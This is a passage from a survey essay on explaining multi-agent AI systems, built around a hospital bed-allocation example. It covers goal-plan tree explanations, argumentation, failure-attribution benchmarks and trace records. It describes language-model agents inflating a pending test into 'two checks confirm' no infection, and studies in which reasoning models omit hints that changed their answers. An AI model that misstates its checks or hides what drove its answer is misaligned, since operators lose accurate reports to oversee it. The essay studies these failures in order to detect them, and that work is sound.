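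Interviewees who saw the checklist from the start named 11.7 needs each, so Klünder recommends showing it later. This seems sensible, but the evidence is thin because each group had nine people and the interviews where the checklist came later lasted about four minutes longer. For a multi-agent system, the questions about contributions, information, disagreement, assumptions, missing checks and limits could serve as the checklist.

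A longer list of user needs is not necessarily better. Klünder describes a "why-not mentality", in which people tend to say yes when asked if they want an explanation because they see no downside to having it. An operator with eight patients waiting would soon find that explanations take time to read. It may help to ask what the operator would give up for an explanation, or to watch a busy shift and note what people look up.

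People also can't ask for information they don't know exists. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that summarises what language-model agents did, to help people find faults. Five of its 12 test users said it showed them things they had never told their agents to report, such as the agents' own assessment of their progress. One noticed that the agents had counted a new plan as progress although it had got no further than the old one, and traced this to how the agents judged progress. She would probably not have asked for that information in an interview beforehand.

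Sometimes people want something other than an explanation. Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing trust requirements*, reviewed the literature, interviewed six employees and held a workshop with five AI experts before building a multi-agent chatbot for questions about human resources. They found that reliability was the main factor in whether people would adopt it. If bed managers also put reliability first, the designers should spend more of their effort on making the system's bed assignments reliable.

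Interviews are a good way to learn what information people want and which words they use. The words matter because a reply that refers to a "precondition" will puzzle a nurse who would call it a rule. But interviews cannot show whether the information would help. Someone may want a confidence score and then make worse decisions with it. To find out, researchers have to give the information to some people and not others, include cases where the system is wrong, and compare the decisions. They need the same kind of test to find out how much detail to give.

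### One booking and five people

People other than the operator also have questions about a bed. *Evaluating Dissemination and Implementation Strategies to Develop Clinical Software* (2021), a study of software for managing hospital beds, included emergency nurses, floor nurses, bed managers and service directors. Patients, developers and auditors have their own questions.

The table lists questions that five people might ask about the booking of 201a for Patient8. The questions are guesses based on the example, and a designer would need to test them with real staff and patients. The bed manager is the operator.

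| Who asks | Question | Where the answer must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Bed manager | Why did the system find 201a when it had just found no bed? | The trace, with both requests to the optimiser and the exception that only the later one contained |
| Bed manager | Which hospital rules did the system not check? | The rules in the system, compared with the hospital's own document |
| Ward doctor | Does the system know what care Patient8 needs now? | The patient's record as the database agent read it, with the time of the last change |
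| Ward doctor | Will the bed be clean by 19:00? | The ward's cleaning record |
| Patient | Why am I in a room meant for another age group? | The rule, the exception and the nurse's reason for granting it |
| Patient | What would have got me a different bed? | A new run of the optimiser with the patient's details changed |
| Developer | Did the optimiser receive the exception as the nurse meant it? | The nurse's words, the assistant's stored version and the constraints sent to the optimiser |
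| Developer | Would the same request produce the same bed again? | Saved copies of the bed data, the rules and the software version |
| Auditor | Who granted the exception, and were they allowed to? | The trace for the name, and the hospital's staff records for the authority |
| Auditor | How often does an exception for one bed end up covering another? | The traces of many bookings |

Several of these answers need records that the agents would not normally produce. The optimiser that Engelmann and colleagues describe uses a standard solver, which needs the constraints but not the nurse's reason. Unless the assistant asks for that reason and stores it, nobody can give it to the patient later. Answering the developer's question about repeating the result also requires a saved copy of the list of free beds, because the database agent overwrites the list after each booking.

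Other answers depend on records outside the system. The designers could connect the system to the ward's cleaning record, or decide that this isn't worth the trouble. If they don't connect it, the system should tell the doctor that it does not know whether 201a is clean, and give the ward's telephone number.

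## Building agents that can report their beliefs, goals and preferences

Some questions about bed 201a concern a single agent's choice. For example, the bed manager may ask why the assistant used the nurse's exception in its search. If the assistant is a BDI agent, its program already contains its options, the condition on each option and the goal they served. An explainer, a program that answers users' questions about an agent, can combine this information with a record of the run to work out which reasons applied.

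*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes a method for building agents that can explain their actions. Every explanation consists of desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences between options. These categories come from Bertram Malle's research on the reasons people give for their own actions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the method to questions of the form "why this rather than that?".

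### The goal-plan tree

The method starts from a goal-plan tree, which shows every way an agent's program lets it pursue a goal. The overall goal is at the top. Each goal's children are smaller goals or actions, and every branch ends in an action. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can do it, and effects, which are true afterwards. Where the agent has a choice, each option can also have a condition that must be true before the agent may take it.

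Winikoff distinguishes five types of goal by what the agent does with the children:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Carries out every child, in any order |
| seq | Carries out every child, in a fixed order |
| one | Picks one child from those whose conditions hold |
| sone | Goes through the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Takes the only child whose condition holds, because the conditions exclude one another |

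The published example is an agent that wants coffee. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and the machine needs a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a better machine in her office. The shop sells good coffee, but it is expensive. The tree looks like this:

- Get coffee (one)
  - If a staff card is available: get kitchen coffee (seq)
    - Get a staff card (one)
      - If the agent has its own card: fetch own card
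      - If a colleague is available: borrow the colleague's card
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Make the coffee
  - If Ann is in her office: get office coffee (seq)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a coffee pod
    - Make the coffee
  - If the agent has money: get shop coffee (seq)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Collect the coffee

### Answering "why did you do that?"

Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks why it fetched its own card. The explainer finds that action in the tree and collects reasons according to five rules:

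1. It includes each goal above the action, but leaves out goals of the three types that involve a choice, because the option taken is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells the user more than "I wanted coffee".
2. It includes the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about. Being in the kitchen is a precondition of making the coffee, but the agent had just walked there.
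3. It includes the condition on the action itself and on each goal above it.
4. Wherever the agent had a choice on the way down to the action, it includes the conditions that ruled out other options. For a sone goal, only options earlier in the order count, because the agent never reached the later ones. For an xone goal, the explainer adds nothing, because the condition that held already implies that the others did not.
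5. At each goal of type one, if another option was available and the agent did not take it, the explainer reports that the agent preferred the option it took.

These rules give a full answer with six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | A goal above the action |
| It had its own card | A precondition of the action, and also the condition on it |
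| A staff card was available | The condition on getting kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | The condition that ruled out office coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | An available option that it did not take |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | An available option that it did not take |

Each factor has a time attached because Ann may be back in her office by the time anyone asks. The explainer therefore needs a record of which conditions held when the agent made its choice. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari also rely on such a record, and reconstruct the moment of choice from the agent's plans and a trace. *AgentSpeaX Explain Actually* presents an explainer that works from the traces of Jason, the programming language used for the bed-allocation agents.

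Telling the user only that the agent preferred one option may not satisfy them. Winikoff and colleagues let programmers label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and rank these attributes by importance. The explainer can then report that the agent chose the shop because its coffee is the best and quality matters most. Their original method also covers failures. If the agent walks to Ann's office and finds she has just left for a meeting, its reasons for going to the shop include the failed attempt to get coffee from her.

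### Answering "why that rather than something else?"

Suppose the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's. Both are ways to get a staff card, and the agent's goal would have been kitchen coffee either way. Winikoff uses the question to filter the full answer, removing whatever does not distinguish the two actions.

Goals that lie above both actions are left out, along with the conditions on them. This removes the desire for kitchen coffee and the fact that a staff card was available.

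The explainer keeps only choices at or below the point where the paths to the two actions divide, which here is "get a staff card". Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee belong to the earlier choice of where to get coffee, so the explainer leaves them out.

Two factors remain. The agent had its own card, and it preferred using that to borrowing one.

The filter also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that a user surprised by an earlier action would have asked about that action instead. This is plausible for someone who watches an agent step by step, but less so for a bed manager who sees only the final suggestion. The manager may ask about the suggestion when the surprising action came several steps earlier.

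How much the filter removes depends on the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the paths divide at the top of the tree, and the rules return all six factors. One factor, that Ann was out, has nothing to do with the shop. It is included because the explainer reports every option ruled out where the paths divide, not just the one the user asked about.

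If the user asks only "why your own card?", the explainer has to guess the foil, the action the user expected instead. It works out the contrastive answer for each action the agent could have started with instead and combines them. In the coffee example, the agent could have set off for the office or the shop, so the combined answer again has six factors. An interface that asks users what they expected could often give them a much shorter answer.

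### How much shorter the answers become

To measure the saving, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, and every goal had two to five children. These limits came from an existing tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For each action in each tree, a program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for every possible foil.

Contrastive answers were much shorter than full answers, especially when the full answer was long. Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the median length of contrastive answers stayed roughly constant. This is probably because a full answer includes preconditions from everything the agent has already done, while a contrastive answer covers only the action in question.

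The simulation probably exaggerates the difference. In the published code, the random actions have preconditions but no effects, so an earlier step can never meet a later step's preconditions. In real programs earlier steps often do, which shortens the full answer. For example, making coffee in the kitchen requires the agent to have a card and be in the kitchen, and its earlier steps have ensured both. Still, Winikoff found large reductions on two trees written by other researchers, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

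Shorter answers are easier to read but not necessarily more useful. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence that answers with a single factor are too short. When Winikoff tested contrastive answers on people, the participants did not always prefer them to full answers.

### Why the assistant used the exception

The same method could explain part of the booking for Patient8. Suppose the assistant's program works as follows. If the bed the operator named is suitable, the assistant confirms it. Otherwise, if the operator accepts its offer to look for another bed, it sends a request to the optimiser and reports the result. The first request includes only the nurse's restriction. If that search fails and the nurse agrees, the assistant sends another request that adds the nurse's exception.

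Both choices are of type sone, because the assistant tries its options in a fixed order. The full answer to "why did you add the exception?" has five factors:

- The assistant wanted to find another bed.
- The operator had accepted its offer to look for one.
- Bed 202b was unsuitable.
- The search with only the restriction had failed.
- The nurse had agreed to the use of the exception.

If the bed manager asks why the assistant added the exception instead of sending only the restriction, the reply leaves out the first three. It could be "A search without the exception found no bed, and the nurse agreed that I could use it." This reply contains no preference because the assistant did not choose between two available options.

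This answer covers the request to the optimiser but does not explain why the optimiser returned 201a rather than another bed that met the same constraints. The assistant's tree has no separate branches for individual beds. Engelmann and colleagues leave the choice of bed to a linear programming solver, GLPSol, so an explanation would have to come from the constraints and the quantity that the solver maximises.

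### Answers built from arguments

One of the assistant's reasons was that bed 202b was unsuitable. If the operator asks how the assistant knows this, the explanation has to come from the ontology agent's inference, which was based on the hospital's rules. The goal-plan tree cannot explain the belief because the assistant did not choose it.

In *Explaining Semantic Reasoning using Argumentation*, Ferreira, Panisson and colleagues produce such explanations with argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of argument with blanks for the particulars. One of the 40 rules that experts wrote for the bed-allocation system becomes this scheme: if a patient needs one level of care and a bed is for a different level, the bed is unsuitable for that patient.

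When an agent queries a reasoning program about whether a bed is unsuitable, the program returns its conclusion with the rules and facts it used. The explainer turns each rule into a scheme and fills in the blanks with the facts. Each scheme has a sentence template that turns the result into ordinary language. *A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems* provides schemes and templates that developers can import, including a set for bed allocation.

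In the published example, an operator tries to put patient2 in bed 101b and asks why the assistant objects. The argument has four steps:

1. Patient1 needs semi-intensive care and occupies bed 101a, so 101a is a semi-intensive bed.
2. Bed 101a is in room 101, so room 101 is a semi-intensive room.
3. Bed 101b is also in room 101, so it is a semi-intensive bed too.
4. Patient2 needs minimal care, so bed 101b is unsuitable.

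The assistant's reply takes eight rather repetitive sentences to say this. An operator with a queue of patients would probably prefer the last step alone. But the earlier steps show that 101b counts as semi-intensive only because of the patient in the next bed. This is useful because an operator who knows that patient1 is about to leave could ask again in an hour.

This explanation is faithful because it consists of the rules and facts that produced the conclusion. The operator can also dispute one step without rejecting the rest, for example by pointing out that patient1 has already moved.

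Argumentation schemes can also represent reasons for believing what a person says. In one that Ferreira and colleagues describe, the agent accepts a claim because the person making it has a role that involves knowing about the subject. Their example is a doctor called John who says that smoking causes cancer. If the assistant accepted the nurse's exception on this basis, its explanation would include the premise that a nurse's role covers exceptions to the rule on age groups. An auditor could check that premise against the hospital's policy.

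Agents may also have arguments on both sides, as with the rule on age groups and the nurse's exception to it. An explanation should then give the losing argument as well as the winning one.

The operator can ask for these arguments one at a time. In Engelmann and colleagues' dialogue system, a participant can assert a claim or accept, question or challenge someone else's, and whoever made the claim must answer a challenge with reasons. If the dispute depends on a category, such as whether 101b is a semi-intensive bed, the participants can discuss that separately. They then return to the main question, even if they could not agree.

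Each participant's claims go into a store that the others can see. Engelmann and colleagues point out that when a side discussion ends, the system can delete its store, which reduces computation. A hospital that expects audits should keep a copy first, because the side discussion may contain the reason for the decision.

### Finding where the user and the agent disagree

A list of an agent's reasons may include many that the user already knows. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) instead use dialogue to find where the user and the agent differ. They assume that the user has a rough idea of how the agent works and expected it to do something else. The explanation is complete when the user and the agent have found a difference that explains why the agent did not act as the user expected.

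In one simplified design, the agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it observes, picks the applicable plan with the highest priority, and carries it out. If both sides apply these steps correctly but expect different actions, they must disagree about which plans exist, which has priority, or what the agent observed.

The dialogue begins when someone asks why the agent did or did not do something at a particular time. Asking about an action leads to the plan behind it, asking why the agent picked that plan leads to the beliefs that made it applicable, and asking about a belief leads to an observation or an earlier plan that added the belief. After each answer, the other side can accept it, ask for a further reason or contradict it.

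In one example, a robot has to pass through a waypoint to reach a site where it will take a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the user asks why it did not go on. The robot asks why it should have. The user cites the plan for moving on, which requires the robot to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of reaching the sampling site, and to believe that the terrain is safe. The robot agrees that it met the first two conditions but says that at step 15 it stopped believing the terrain was safe. When the user asks why, the robot says it observed that the terrain was not safe. The user had assumed that it still was.

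In another example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. The user expected it to inspect the walls, but it inspected the barrels. The user thought the wall inspection had priority, whereas the program gives both inspections the same priority. No observation was wrong, so checking the robot's sensors would have wasted time.

Dennis and Oren prove that the dialogue always ends, because the chain of reasons leads back through earlier moments to the start of the run. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will uncover a cause. But the dialogue can be very long, since its maximum length grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of conditions in a plan and the number of time steps. With 20 plans, three conditions each and 100 steps, that product is 6,000.

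In practice, the length of a dialogue depends on what people ask. Many of the dialogues the program generated contained pointless digressions, and Dennis and Oren chose short, sensible ones as their examples. They therefore add a strategy in which participants ask "why" only about things they disagree with.

The "human" in these examples was a second program. The method assumes that both sides reason without mistakes, but real users make them. A tired operator may forget a rule and then insist that the system is wrong. Dennis and Oren leave such cases to future work. They also cover only one agent at a time.

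Even so, this approach seems well suited to staff who know the rules. Suppose an operator thinks bed 202b is fine for Patient8 because the patient needs only minimal care. The dialogue would skip the rules that the operator and the agent agree on and arrive at the patient's record, which lists intensive care. It would not settle whether the operator or the agent is right, because the record comes from outside the agent and the agent has no further reasons to give. Somebody would have to check the patient's condition.

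### One run described for different readers

Operators and developers may ask about the same event but need different descriptions of it. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) proposes producing all of these descriptions from one log. The platform that runs the agents automatically records each change in their beliefs, goals and plans, so programmers do not have to decide in advance what to log.

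The explainer turns the log into a narrative, which is a list of events in plain sentences. If the user asks about an event, the explainer selects the earlier events that caused it. Yan and colleagues describe three levels of narrative. The implementation level is for developers and follows the programming language closely. The design level is for system designers and uses only beliefs, desires and intentions. The domain level is for end users and describes events in terms of their own work. This would also let explanations refer to the system's requirements.

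Each level builds on the one below and leaves out some of its detail. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, gives sentence templates for the two lower levels. The table applies them to the moment the assistant starts looking for another bed. The last row is a guess at what an operator would want to read.

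| Reader | Description of the event |
|---|---|
| Developer | "Goal find_bed(patient8) created, state: pending", followed by further entries when the agent selects a plan and creates an intention |
| Designer | "I committed to desire find_bed(patient8), and it became a new intention" |
| Operator | "Bed 202b is unsuitable for Patient8, so I am looking for another bed." |

The prototype produces only the developer's and the designer's versions. The operator's version needs knowledge that is not in the log, such as the hospital's own terms and which events matter to staff. Much of the work of explaining the system to its users therefore remains, because someone would have to collect this knowledge from them and write rules for grouping the technical events.

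Yan and colleagues leave each level to define what counts as a cause, and acknowledge that the quality of the explanations depends on this definition. If the rules linked the search for a new bed to the operator's last message instead of to the finding that 202b was unsuitable, the explanation would still read well but would be misleading.

Having several levels is useful when an explanation is wrong. If the operator reports a strange sentence, a developer can trace it to the underlying log entries and see whether the agent made a mistake or the explainer misdescribed what the agent did.

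### When the program's structure does not make the choice

The reasons in a goal-plan tree are faithful only if the agent chose in the way the tree describes, which is not guaranteed even for BDI agents. The agent that Dennis and Oren describe, for example, picks at random between two plans of equal priority. If the tree showed these plans as options of type one, the explanation would wrongly state that the robot preferred inspecting barrels to inspecting walls. Programmers therefore have to check that the tree matches how their platform breaks ties.

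The problem is much greater when a language model makes the choice. Suppose a designer keeps the assistant's tree but lets a language model read the conversation and pick an option. If the program enforces the tree's conditions, they can still explain why the assistant was allowed to use the exception, but not why the model picked it over the other allowed options. If the explainer applied the rule on preferences, it would report that the assistant preferred to use the exception, which only restates what it did.

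An explainer can still ascribe beliefs and goals to an agent without a BDI program. Winikoff suggests that his method could perhaps work for such agents if researchers first built a statistical model of their behaviour and then ascribed beliefs and intentions to them. The resulting answers might help an operator predict what an agent will do next, but they would describe a pattern in its behaviour, and the agent might not contain anything that corresponds to the stated belief. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) likewise note in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that an explanation constructed after a decision might not follow the reasoning that led to it.

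Designers can avoid some of this by deciding which choices a language model may make. A model could turn the operator's words into a request and phrase the reply, while an explicit program checks the rules and picks the next step. The bed-allocation system already works much like this, using a language service to identify what the operator is asking for. The assistant's reasons for its choice would then be faithful, but only from the point where it received the request. If the language service mistook "202b" for "203b", the assistant could accurately explain why it rejected the wrong bed. It would help if each reply repeated the request as the assistant received it.

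## Tracing a joint result back to the agents that produced it

A BDI agent's program is enough to explain that agent's own choices, but not why Patient8 got bed 201a and another patient did not, because that also depended on the other agents and on everyone who was waiting. To explain a joint result, someone has to work out what each participant contributed and then decide how much of that the person asking may know.

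### Why did that patient get the bed?

When a program divides a scarce resource among people who want different things, they may not know its goal, because that goal depends on everyone's preferences. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) argues that such decisions need explanations that take fairness, envy and privacy into account.

In one of their examples, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is annoyed that it drops Alice off first. The system could truthfully tell Bob any of the following:

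- Sharing the taxi saves him $10.
- Stopping for Alice adds 5 minutes to his trip, while dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers.
- Alice teaches at 8 am and would be late.

Mentioning the saving reveals nothing about Alice, but it doesn't explain the order of the stops. Comparing the delays explains the order and reveals little that Bob won't see from the taxi. Alice's class may be the most persuasive reason, but mentioning it reveals something about her job and timetable to a stranger.

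A hospital has a similar choice when a patient asks why someone else got a particular bed. The invented answers below show how disclosure can increase.

| Possible answer | What it discloses about other patients |
|---|---|
| "You need minimal care, and that bed is for intensive care." | Nothing, if the bed's category is fixed |
| "With you in that bed, we could have placed only 11 of the 12 people waiting." | A total |
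| "Someone else had a higher medical priority." | A fact about whoever is in the bed |
| "The other patient has an infection." | A diagnosis |

To give the answer about 11 of the 12, the hospital would run the optimiser again with the patient who asked assigned to the disputed bed, then compare the results. If the new allocation were just as good, the hospital would have to answer that the system could have chosen either patient.

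Leaving out names does not always protect people's privacy. In another of Kraus and colleagues' examples, Bob has to teach from 3 pm to 4 pm, which he dislikes, because Alice cannot teach after 2 pm. The explanation "No other teacher was free" hides Alice's identity in a large school, but not if she and Bob are the only teachers. Similarly, a patient in a room with two beds could easily work out who "someone else" was.

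Kraus and colleagues want explanations to increase the user's satisfaction, and suggest generating several true explanations and using machine learning to predict which one a particular user will like best. This could easily mislead people by omission. Bob might be content with the $10 and never learn how the system weighed his time against Alice's. A patient whom the hospital treated unfairly ought to be less satisfied after a good explanation. The hospital would do better to decide in advance what it may disclose and give every patient the most informative answer within those limits. Kraus and colleagues propose a research programme but don't test a system, so they offer no evidence on how patients would react.

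### Who introduced a claim and who repeated it

Language-model agents pass claims to each other in ordinary sentences, and a claim can change on the way. Suppose a hospital used three such agents to decide whether Patient8 could share a room:

| Sender | Input | Tool result | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | A request for Patient8's infection status | "Swab taken, result pending" | "No infection recorded." |
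| Rules agent | The records agent's message | None | "Patient8 has no infection, so a shared room is allowed." |
| Coordinator | Both messages | None | "Two checks confirm that Patient8 does not need isolation." |

An operator who saw only the coordinator's message would think two agents had checked for an infection. The trace shows that only one agent looked anything up and the result was not yet known.

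To find where a claim came from, an investigator can check, for each message that contains it, whether the sender had already received it. If so, the sender repeated the claim; otherwise, the sender took it from a tool or introduced it. The records agent's message was true but left out the pending test. The rules agent turned "no infection recorded" into "no infection", and the coordinator added the claim that two checks had been made.

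The investigator therefore needs each message, its sender, the exact input the sender received and the unedited tool result. Messages alone would not show whether the rules agent had copied the records agent or reached the same conclusion from its own search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format for such records, which also includes the time, any error and an identifier for the agent that triggered the current one. It has no field for the version of the model, prompt or rules, which a developer also needs to repeat the run or to tell whether a later change has already fixed the problem. The standard record that Raza and colleagues propose would add digital fingerprints of the evidence, which would help an auditor notice later alterations.

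Software can do part of this tracing. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, linking steps through handoffs between agents and through numbers, identifiers or phrases that recur in different steps. This would easily connect two messages that mention bed 202b. It would be less likely to connect "no infection" with "does not need isolation", which share no distinctive words, so a person or a language model still has to compare the meanings.

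### XAgen: a tool for people who repair agent teams

Real traces are much longer than three messages, and not everyone who has to read them is a programmer. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) began with interviews with 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation: seven developers, one engineering manager, two research scientists and two experts in other fields who knew little about AI.

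All 12 practitioners said that existing tools were hard to learn, and one thought a new user would need a week to get started. They also said that agents carry on after obvious mistakes, that judging the output often takes an expert in the subject, and that nobody can interrupt a run. One sometimes waited ten minutes to see whether a fix had worked. Another had three agents working in a loop and did not know how to decide which to credit for a result. They wanted a clear picture of the log, a way to attribute failures to particular agents, and checks on the output.

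XAgen has three functions that respond to these requests:

- **A flowchart of the log.** Agents, tasks and tools appear as blocks, which light up in turn as the system runs. Users can replay earlier states.
- **Human feedback.** Users can comment on the output of a block, change the agent's instructions and run the system again.
- **Automatic error identification.** A language model acts as a judge. It scores each task's output against goals set in advance and any comments from users, and gives its reasons. A ring on each block shows the success rate over past runs.

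Eight people from the same organisation tried XAgen on two tasks, improving a badly designed webpage and producing an academic literature review with a summary table. The researchers had deliberately set the agents up to do poor work. For example, one version of the table listed only authors, years and links. Participants had to find out what was wrong and change the agents' instructions. Each participant used both XAgen and raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial dashboard, and the researchers varied the order.

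Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most, although several found the outputs too dense to read. The feedback function got the lowest ratings, partly because the 20-minute sessions left too little time to improve the agents over several rounds.

These results show that eight colleagues preferred XAgen, but not that it helped them find errors, because Wang et al. did not measure how quickly or accurately participants located the faults. They also did not test versions of the tool with one function removed, so the separate effect of each function is unknown. They plan to do both.

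The missing accuracy figures matter most for the judge. Three participants valued it for showing which agent was responsible, and some copied its comments straight into their prompts. One called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". If the judge had identified the wrong agent, these participants might have tried to fix an agent that was working properly and still given the tool a high rating.

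### How often software finds the right agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for measuring how well language models can identify which agent caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. The agents were trying to answer questions that required work such as searching websites or reading files.

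For each run, experts named the decisive error and the agent that made it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps adapt correctly to the change. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened if the steps had been corrected, but nobody corrected the steps and ran the systems again. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers before the three discussed the cases and agreed on a label.

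Choosing the earliest error is a convention, and it may not match what an investigator wants to know. In the infection example, the rules agent could have avoided the mistake, but the coordinator could also have caught it by reading the record. If the coordinator's job was to check the other agents, the hospital might reasonably consider the coordinator's failure more serious.

The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 per cent for identifying the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing each method with simple rules that ignore the content, such as always blaming the first step. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026)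 report that this rule finds the right step in 16.1 per cent of the algorithm-generated runs and 1.7 per cent of the hand-designed ones, or about 11.5 per cent overall. The best step accuracy in 2025 was therefore only about 2.7 percentage points higher than the rule's.

Tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it is difficult partly because a failed run usually contains many mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 mistakes in each. The agents later repaired 62 per cent of the mistakes that were not decisive.

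The most noticeable mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant webpage. The agent's failed attempts to recover looked worse than the click that caused them.

Newer methods therefore try to separate the source of an error from the steps that merely pass it on. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to earlier steps. It then works forward, marking where an error enters, changes or disappears, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which of them,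 if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a filter, DuoTrace, that shortens the log. DuoTrace learns what successful runs look like and keeps the most unusual 20 per cent of steps, along with the steps directly connected to them. Another program, CORRECT, then searches the remaining steps for the error.

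The table gives the percentage of runs in which each approach found the exact step.

| Approach | Hand-designed system | Algorithm-generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Tracing how errors spread (Liao and colleagues) | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Reading a model's internal states (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 34.5 | 47.6 |
| Training on labelled failures (Jin and colleagues) | 33.3 | 45.4 |
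| Simply asking Claude Opus 4.6 (Qi and colleagues) | 27.6 | 46.8 |

Over all 184 runs, DuoTrace with CORRECT identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent and the exact step in 50.0 per cent, the best overall result among these approaches. This is a large improvement in little more than a year. Some of the improvement probably comes from better language models, since simply asking Claude Opus 4.6 works almost as well as several specialised methods. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and might do better still.

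The ranking of the approaches means little. Liao and colleagues improved on the previous best result for the hand-designed system by 3.45 percentage points, or two more runs out of 58. Results also depend on who runs the test and which language model they use. CHIEF, an older method, found the exact step in 29.3 per cent of the hand-designed system's runs in Liao and colleagues' comparison and 24.1 per cent in Jin and colleagues'. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested it on half the runs, where it scored 14.9 per cent.

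Much higher figures are possible on other data. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Jin and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent on Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 runs into which researchers had inserted errors. They had trained their method on other runs from the same collection. Errors that arise naturally in an unfamiliar system are likely to be harder to find.

At this level of accuracy, the software is more useful for giving developers a list of steps to check than for telling an operator which agent was at fault. On runs from one system in another benchmark, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the right step first in 35.7 per cent of cases but put it among the top five in 78.0 per cent, and developers can check five steps far more quickly than they can read a log of 150.

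All these methods also start from a run already known to have failed. An operator deciding whether to book bed 201a does not yet know whether the run has failed, and a method that always attributes failure to an agent would do so even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Why an agent's stated reasoning may not be faithful

A developer who finds a suspicious step will probably read the reasoning the agent wrote there. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. This text can influence the answer because the model continues from it, but other parts of the input can also influence the answer without appearing in the text.

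Researchers can test whether a stated reason is faithful by changing something in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but reasoning can read well even when it leaves out a decisive influence.

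In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a small language model was given two other agents' answers to five earlier questions, where one agent had always been right and the other always wrong. The model was then given both agents' answers to a new question, with their reasoning, and had to produce its own answer. After training on such cases, the model Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5 per cent of a set of mathematics problems correctly.

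The researchers then swapped the agents' roles, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly, but accuracy fell only to 81.1 per cent. The model's choices had depended mostly on the new answers rather than the record. An explanation such as "I followed this agent because it has always been right" would have described the agent's record correctly but given the wrong reason for the model's choice.

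Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that a model's text can leave out relevant information. They showed a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a whole log and asked which step had caused the failure. It was right in 17.5 per cent of the algorithm-generated runs, while their method, which analyses the same model's internal numerical states, was right in 47.6 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair because the method also used a collection of other failed runs, but the internal states evidently contained useful information that was missing from the model's answers.

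A trace can therefore reliably record what an agent received and sent without showing which parts of the input mattered. To find out, a developer can repeat one step with part of the input removed. In the infection example, the developer could run the coordinator without the rules agent's message and see whether it still ruled out isolation. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the developer would need to run each version several times. Even then, the developer would learn how the coordinator tends to behave with that input, but could not be certain what happened on the original occasion.

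### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Agreement among agents deserves extra confidence only if they had separate grounds for their answers, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters.

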